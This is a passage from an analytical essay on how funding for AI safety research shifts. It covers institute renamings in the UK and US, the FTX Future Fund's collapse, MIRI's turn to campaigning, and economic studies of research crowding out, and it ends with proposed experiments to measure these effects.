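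The next call is a better test because the institute opened it on 5 March 2025, under the new name. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme on subjects such as misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page invited applications on four security challenges and also welcomed other work on safe and secure AI. It listed the systemic programme as closed and gave no date for the larger projects. The £4.5 million planned for the systemic programme's later phases is close to the Challenge Fund's £5 million, but this could be a coincidence.

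The Alignment Project, the largest grant programme the institute has run under its new name, funds research on alignment, the traditional core of technical AI safety. Its funding grew from £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million in February 2026, when it announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million. The UK government described alignment as "crucial for the security of advanced AI systems", so officials had relabelled the work to fit the institute's new name, as applicants relabel theirs to fit a funding call.

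The name change itself therefore seems to have shifted little funding in Britain. Kyle's decision about bias was a real restriction, but a minister could have given the same instruction to an AI Safety Institute. Alignment researchers did well after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. The institute still uses the word, and in November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

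### The American institute

In the US, the political decision clearly came before the new name. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

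Three months earlier, NIST had changed its agreement with members of the institute's research consortium. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the new agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members, and that NIST now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The previous version had encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth.

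Kyle said that the British institute wouldn't focus on bias, whereas NIST replaced one concern about bias with another. A team that tests whether a model ranks job applicants differently by race could have described its work to NIST as fairness research in 2024, but would have had to describe it differently a year later. The agreement covers voluntary collaboration and doesn't pay the partners, so a researcher whose subject was dropped from it would lose access and standing before losing money.

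Lutnick made CAISI the government's main point of contact for AI companies that want their models tested. It evaluates risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and checks foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities and covert influence. It also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

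Some of the institute's earlier work continued. It had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and both companies were still working with CAISI a year later. Weapons and cyber-attacks had also been among its concerns under Biden. The clearest changes were that it dropped fairness as a concern and began to focus on foreign competitors.

CAISI began with far less money to redirect than its British counterpart. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with £66 million (nearly $90 million) for the British institute. A cut or an increase after June 2025 would show up in CAISI's 2026 spending and staff numbers, but even a large change would have several possible causes, since the same administration was also cutting jobs across the federal government. The policy change reflected in the new name had also begun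 months before the renaming.

### A network without "safety" in its name

The UK, the US, seven other countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. By March 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reproduces an answer by the minister Baroness Lloyd.

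The new name suggests a narrower purpose. At its launch, the network planned to work on research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Lloyd's answer mentions only the science of evaluation and measurement. But joint testing was part of the plan from the start, and the minister's short answer may leave out other activities.

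The old name had also become inaccurate, because two of the founding members no longer called themselves safety institutes. Others kept the word, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute and an AI Safety Institute in Australia's industry department, both of which the AI Security Institute lists as backers of the Alignment Project. The US and Canadian governments can both accept the term "measurement" without agreeing on which harms matter, so it may now serve as the boundary object that "AI safety" used to be. The network's new name probably had little direct effect on funding, because the network mainly coordinates work that its members pay for.

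### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is a cleaner comparison because it failed for reasons unrelated to the merits of AI research. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 after misusing customers' deposits. The fund had opened nine months earlier. Its staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

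The hand-sorted dataset of AI safety funding lists $18.7 million in named grants from the Future Fund between February and August 2022, and gives an estimated total of about $32 million. Technical organisations received some of the largest grants, including $6.6 million for Redwood Research. But the fund also gave money through regrantors, many of whom supported individuals and small projects. These smaller recipients probably found the fund's collapse harder to survive than Redwood did, because Redwood already had support from Open Philanthropy.

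Journalism in a neighbouring field also lost funding. Bankman-Fried's family foundation had promised the newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity, and had paid about a third of it when FTX failed. Some organisations that had already received grants had to give money back. The Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

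Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply for emergency support. But it also paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism while it decided how much more selective to be. The collapse therefore also affected people who had never applied to the Future Fund, who now had to compete with more applicants for the remaining money.

Some of the programmes that replaced the Future Fund's were much smaller. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on AI. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in total prizes. Manifund started its regranting programme that year, modelled partly on the Future Fund's.

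Governments more than replaced the lost total. The UK's £100 million taskforce, announced in April 2023, was worth about four times the Future Fund's estimated AI safety grants. But it spent much of its money on its own testing team, which did little to help independent researchers who had lost stipends. ChatGPT came out 19 days after the bankruptcy and made politicians far more interested in AI, so the effect of losing FTX can't be separated from the effect of that interest. Recorded governance grants still rose in 2023, though they might have risen further if the Future Fund had survived.

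FTX's largest payment to an organisation known for safety research was a $500 million investment in Anthropic. Anthropic kept the cash, and the bankruptcy administrators later sold FTX's shares for more than $1.3 billion to repay its creditors. Companies that could attract investors were protected from a funder's collapse in a way that charities were not.

Resources moved in this case even though no label changed. The collapse also made the remaining funders' definitions more important. Before November 2022, a group that Open Philanthropy considered outside its scope could try another large donor with different tastes. For some time afterwards there was no comparable alternative, and groups founded in 2023, such as CAIP, sought funding without one.

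### A research institute turns to campaigning

Until 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, was called the Singularity Institute and put much of its effort into public outreach. It added "research" to its name when it turned to the mathematics of idealised intelligent agents. In 2024 it shifted from research back towards public outreach but kept its name.

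In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would now come before technical research. One reason was disappointment with the research. MIRI's leaders had conceded in 2020 that the main programme they started in 2017 had largely failed, and they had come to think that the whole field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. The other reason was that the public and politicians had become more willing to listen after ChatGPT. MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

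As MIRI's mission changed, its remaining agent foundations researchers left during 2024, while a new technical governance team studied how countries could enforce a halt. This fits the view that organisations follow merit, because the leaders had learned something about their methods and moved their resources accordingly. But MIRI's approach was unusually theoretical, so the change doesn't show that technical work in general was failing. Researchers who run experiments on existing models could reasonably draw a different conclusion.

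MIRI could turn to campaigning partly because it didn't need a grantmaker's approval. Open Philanthropy made its last large grant to MIRI, $7.7 million, in 2020, before that turn, so campaigning can't explain why those grants stopped. In 2021 MIRI received about $20 million in cryptocurrency from two donors, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. It held no public fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025, when it asked for $6 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million.

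MIRI had financial reserves, so its leaders had years to test public reaction to their case for campaigning before they had to persuade donors of it. CAIP asked Congress for much less than a worldwide halt, but it had no such reserves when the main funders turned it down.

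## What experiments and econometric studies show about crowding out

A renamed institute or a bankrupt donor is a single case, so it can't show whether favouring one kind of work usually reduces support for another. That requires a study of many people or many fields, with a comparison group not exposed to the suspected cause. Nobody seems to have run such a study on AI safety grants. The nearest evidence comes from survey experiments on public opinion and from economists' work on medical research and charities.

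### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into two causal steps. The warnings would have to increase hype and investment, and the hype would then have to distract people from present harms. Either step could be false. For example, ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the warnings.

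*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from immediate harms. The three online experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the US and UK. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. ChatGPT rewrote all the items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The second asked instead how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter, and the third asked all three questions.

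Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes regardless of which items they had read.

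The second experiment did find some sign of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that some differences would look real by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The corrected P value was 0.051, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be noise. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a fairer summary than the paper's title. The third experiment was partly a replication of the first two, but no independent team appears to have repeated the work.

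The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepts the finding and objects only to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used when announcing it. It argues that any bias the phrase reveals would be against people who worry about extinction, which makes a result in their favour more believable.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about funding. Survey respondents can rate two dangers highly, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. The few dozen people who recommend AI safety grants have also thought about extinction for years, so an experiment with five headlines wouldn't show how they divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise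 and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible even if the public still cares about them.

Public opinion can still affect budgets through politicians and small donors. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. Several of them have a professional interest in the answer because they work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, but Hoes and Gilardi's ratings support the same conclusion. An advocacy group may therefore have to choose between the message that moves the public and the one its funders want. The Center for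 AI Policy seems to have faced this choice when it mentioned lesser risks to congressional staff and a fund manager complained.

### How much it takes to move a scientist

A funder who thinks a subject is neglected can reserve money for it in a call for proposals. How much this changes what researchers work on depends on how willing they are to switch subjects.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this willingness for scientists who apply to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They can usually propose whatever they like, but the NIH also publishes requests for applications, which set money aside for a stated topic. Myers compared the text of each request with each scientist's earlier publications to see how far the scientist would have to move to answer it. The similarity of two documents *a* and *b* is a sum over all topics *j*:

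Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here λ depends on how often the topic comes up in document *x*, and *f* is how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. Multiplying the two weights turns the square roots into 1/*f*, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal. Two papers on the same rare leukaemia therefore count as much more closely related than two papers that both mention patients.

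Myers then modelled the decision to apply, assuming that a scientist applies if the expected gain is larger than the cost. The gain depends on the money on offer, the number of likely rivals and how well the request fits the scientist's past work. The cost also depends on the fit. Myers used data on which requests scientists answered and which they ignored to estimate how much extra money made up for a poorer fit.

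Myers found that scientists would need about four times the expected funding to prefer a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a fairly small change. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be closer than average to that work, while a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average. The team would need roughly four times the expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue trial. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity affected scientists' decisions to apply about 100 times as much as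 being at the 80th percentile.

The fourfold figure may be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. If staff offer the most money for the subjects scientists like least, scientists will seem less responsive to money than they are.

Suppose a foundation reserves $10 million for civic work on AI. Groups that already do such work will apply for $250,000 each, while a team one standard deviation away from it would want $1 million, if Myers's ratio held. If the foundation offers grants of $250,000, only the existing groups apply, and it funds 40 of them. If 30 of those would have found other money and done the same work anyway, the foundation has spent $1 million for each of the ten new projects, the same as it would have cost to bring in ten outside teams. Most of the money has gone to work that would have happened anyway,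 but it isn't all wasted, because the donors who would have paid for those 30 projects can now fund something else.

Because the ratio concerns *expected* funding, a funder could also attract outsiders by improving their odds of winning a grant. A 10% chance of $250,000 has an expected value of $25,000, a quarter of the value of a 40% chance. Outsiders who suspect that a panel prefers familiar names will estimate their odds to be even lower.

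High switching costs are partly reassuring for critics of AI safety funding, because they mean a narrow technical call won't quickly turn community organisers into interpretability researchers. Civic groups would lose grants before they lost people, and the larger effect would be on newcomers, who have no past work to abandon and can join whichever field has places. Myers also found that the benefits of targeted grants may outweigh their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them are more productive.

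### When a leading scientist dies

Money is only one of the things that keep outsiders away. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to areas of medical research after 452 eminent scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They took the papers each scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life and used the similarity algorithm that Myers later adopted to find articles related to each paper. They treated each set of related articles as a subfield. One paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died in 2003, had 72 related articles.

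Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, before and after each death. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts, so the deaths couldn't reduce the totals directly.

| After the star's death, relative to comparison subfields | Papers | NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| People who had written papers with the star | −20.7% | −23.3% |
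| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| All authors | +5.2% (uncertain) | +4.7% (uncertain) |

Former collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so a large fall in their output and a modest rise in everyone else's left a small overall gain. Most of the newcomers came from other subfields and had published little or nothing in this one. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become very highly cited.

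Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had mostly stayed away by choice, because they didn't want to challenge a famous figure. Few of the stars had been in a position to reject outsiders' papers or grant applications. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. Newcomers arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist.

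A star scientist's collaborators may have affected outsiders' entry into a subfield more than the star did. In the most eminent scientists' subfields, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% after the star's death where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on NIH panels, and didn't rise where more of them had. The second group is small and its estimate is imprecise. The deaths are also weaker evidence on this question than on the main one, because subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ in other ways.

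The finding suggests that a field such as AI safety could be closed to outsiders even if none of them has been turned down. It also fits the suspicion that close professional networks keep a field narrow. But the newcomers did not publish more in total after the star's death. They shifted effort into the star's subfield from other work. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, and point out that gatekeeping may help a very young field build on shared assumptions. People who think AI safety is still at that stage could reasonably cite this in the field's defence.

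### When one funder gives, do others give less?

Economists have studied displacement between funding sources more directly, and their results differ. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) examined research spending at American universities, field by field. When federal funding for a field at a university rose by 1%, funding from non-profits rose by about 0.4%, from industry by about 0.5% and from state and local government by about 0.2%. This is crowding in, but the effect is smaller in dollars than the percentages suggest. In a department with $100 million from the federal government and $10 million from non-profits, an extra $1 million in federal funding would be associated with about $41,000 more from non-profits.

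In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne found that government grants to more than 8,000 American charities displaced private donations worth about 75% of the grants. Most of the drop came from charities fundraising less once they had a grant, and little from donors losing interest. In *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (2014), Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith compared British charities that won lottery-funded grants with charities that had applied and failed. The grants did not displace other income, and small charities gained the most.

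The British comparison is the most useful of the three for AI safety, because the failed applicants had sought the same money. It suggests that a first grant to a small civic group would probably add to its income rather than replace existing donations.

None of these studies tests whether a grant to one kind of work reduces money for another. Crowding in could make such losses worse. If a large grant to an interpretability laboratory persuades other donors that interpretability is worth funding, they may give the laboratory money that would otherwise have gone to governance work. To detect this, Lanahan and colleagues would have had to test whether federal money for chemistry reduced non-profit money for sociology.

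### From medicine to a small field

The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI safety better than their size. In any field, people find it easier to continue what they already do, and newcomers notice who is in charge. But a biologist may need a new instrument costing over $100,000 to change subject, while an AI researcher can usually run a different experiment on the same chips. Switching between technical topics should therefore cost less than Myers's ratio implies, and the speed with which whole interpretability teams changed direction supports this. Switching from technical research to organising, however, requires different skills and contacts, and its cost can't be estimated from the wording of medical papers.

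The bigger difference is that AI safety funding is more concentrated. Medical researchers whom one NIH institute rejects can often try another, and Azoulay and colleagues could average over hundreds of deaths. In AI safety, one funder expects to provide about half of the money Manifund counts for 2026. If its staff changed their minds about civic work, the effect could be far larger than anything in the medical data, and researchers would have only one such event to study. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields where people work together differently. They expect insiders to keep control where research depends on scarce equipment, and freer movement where people work alone or in small groups. Work on the largest AI models may fit the first description.

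### How to test AI safety directly

A funder that scores its applications could compare those that just passed with those that just failed. A proposal that scored 2.8 at the Long-Term Future Fund, just under its recent threshold of 2.9, is probably about as good as one that scored 3.0. Researchers would follow both groups for several years, recording all their income and the kind of work they do. If rejected technical applicants soon found other funders and rejected civic applicants closed down, losing a grant would harm civic work more. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used this method on Dutch early-career grants in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018). Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as narrow losers, partly because the losers applied for less.

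If 50% of rejected applicants and 65% of funded applicants were still in the field after three years, researchers would need about 170 people on each side of the funding threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to compare technical with civic applicants. Several funders would have to pool their records to reach that sample size. Managers who know the threshold may also raise a favoured proposal above it, which would bias the comparison. A lottery among proposals that pass a quality check avoids this, and the UK institute reserved the right to use one for its systemic safety grants.

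Comparisons of applicants just above and below the funding cutoff leave out people who were put off by the call itself. To study them, a funder could randomise the wording, sending half of a list of organisations a call about "global catastrophic risks from AI" and the other half a call about "harms from AI". Both calls would have the same budget, the same judges and the same willingness to fund whatever came in. Everyone at one university or union would get the same version, so that colleagues didn't learn about the other one. Reviewers who hadn't seen either version would then score the proposals. If the broader wording brought in more civic proposals of equal quality, the narrow wording had been keeping good applicants away. If it brought in only weak ones, narrow calls save applicants and reviewers time.

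If 5% of civic groups would answer the narrow call and 8% the broad one, the funder would need to send each version to over 1,000 groups to detect the difference. That is far more than the number now working on AI safety. Most recipients would have to be the groups the experiment is meant to study, such as unions, patients' associations and local newspapers that have never thought of applying.

Neither design shows how a definition affects the total amount donors give, which the earlier worked example depended on. A donation platform could test this by randomly showing visitors either a narrow or a broad description of AI safety, then recording how much they gave and to what. This would work for people who give hundreds or thousands of dollars. The donors who supply most of the field's money are too few for a randomised experiment, so researchers would have to ask them what they would have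 funded under a different definition and judge how much to trust the answers.
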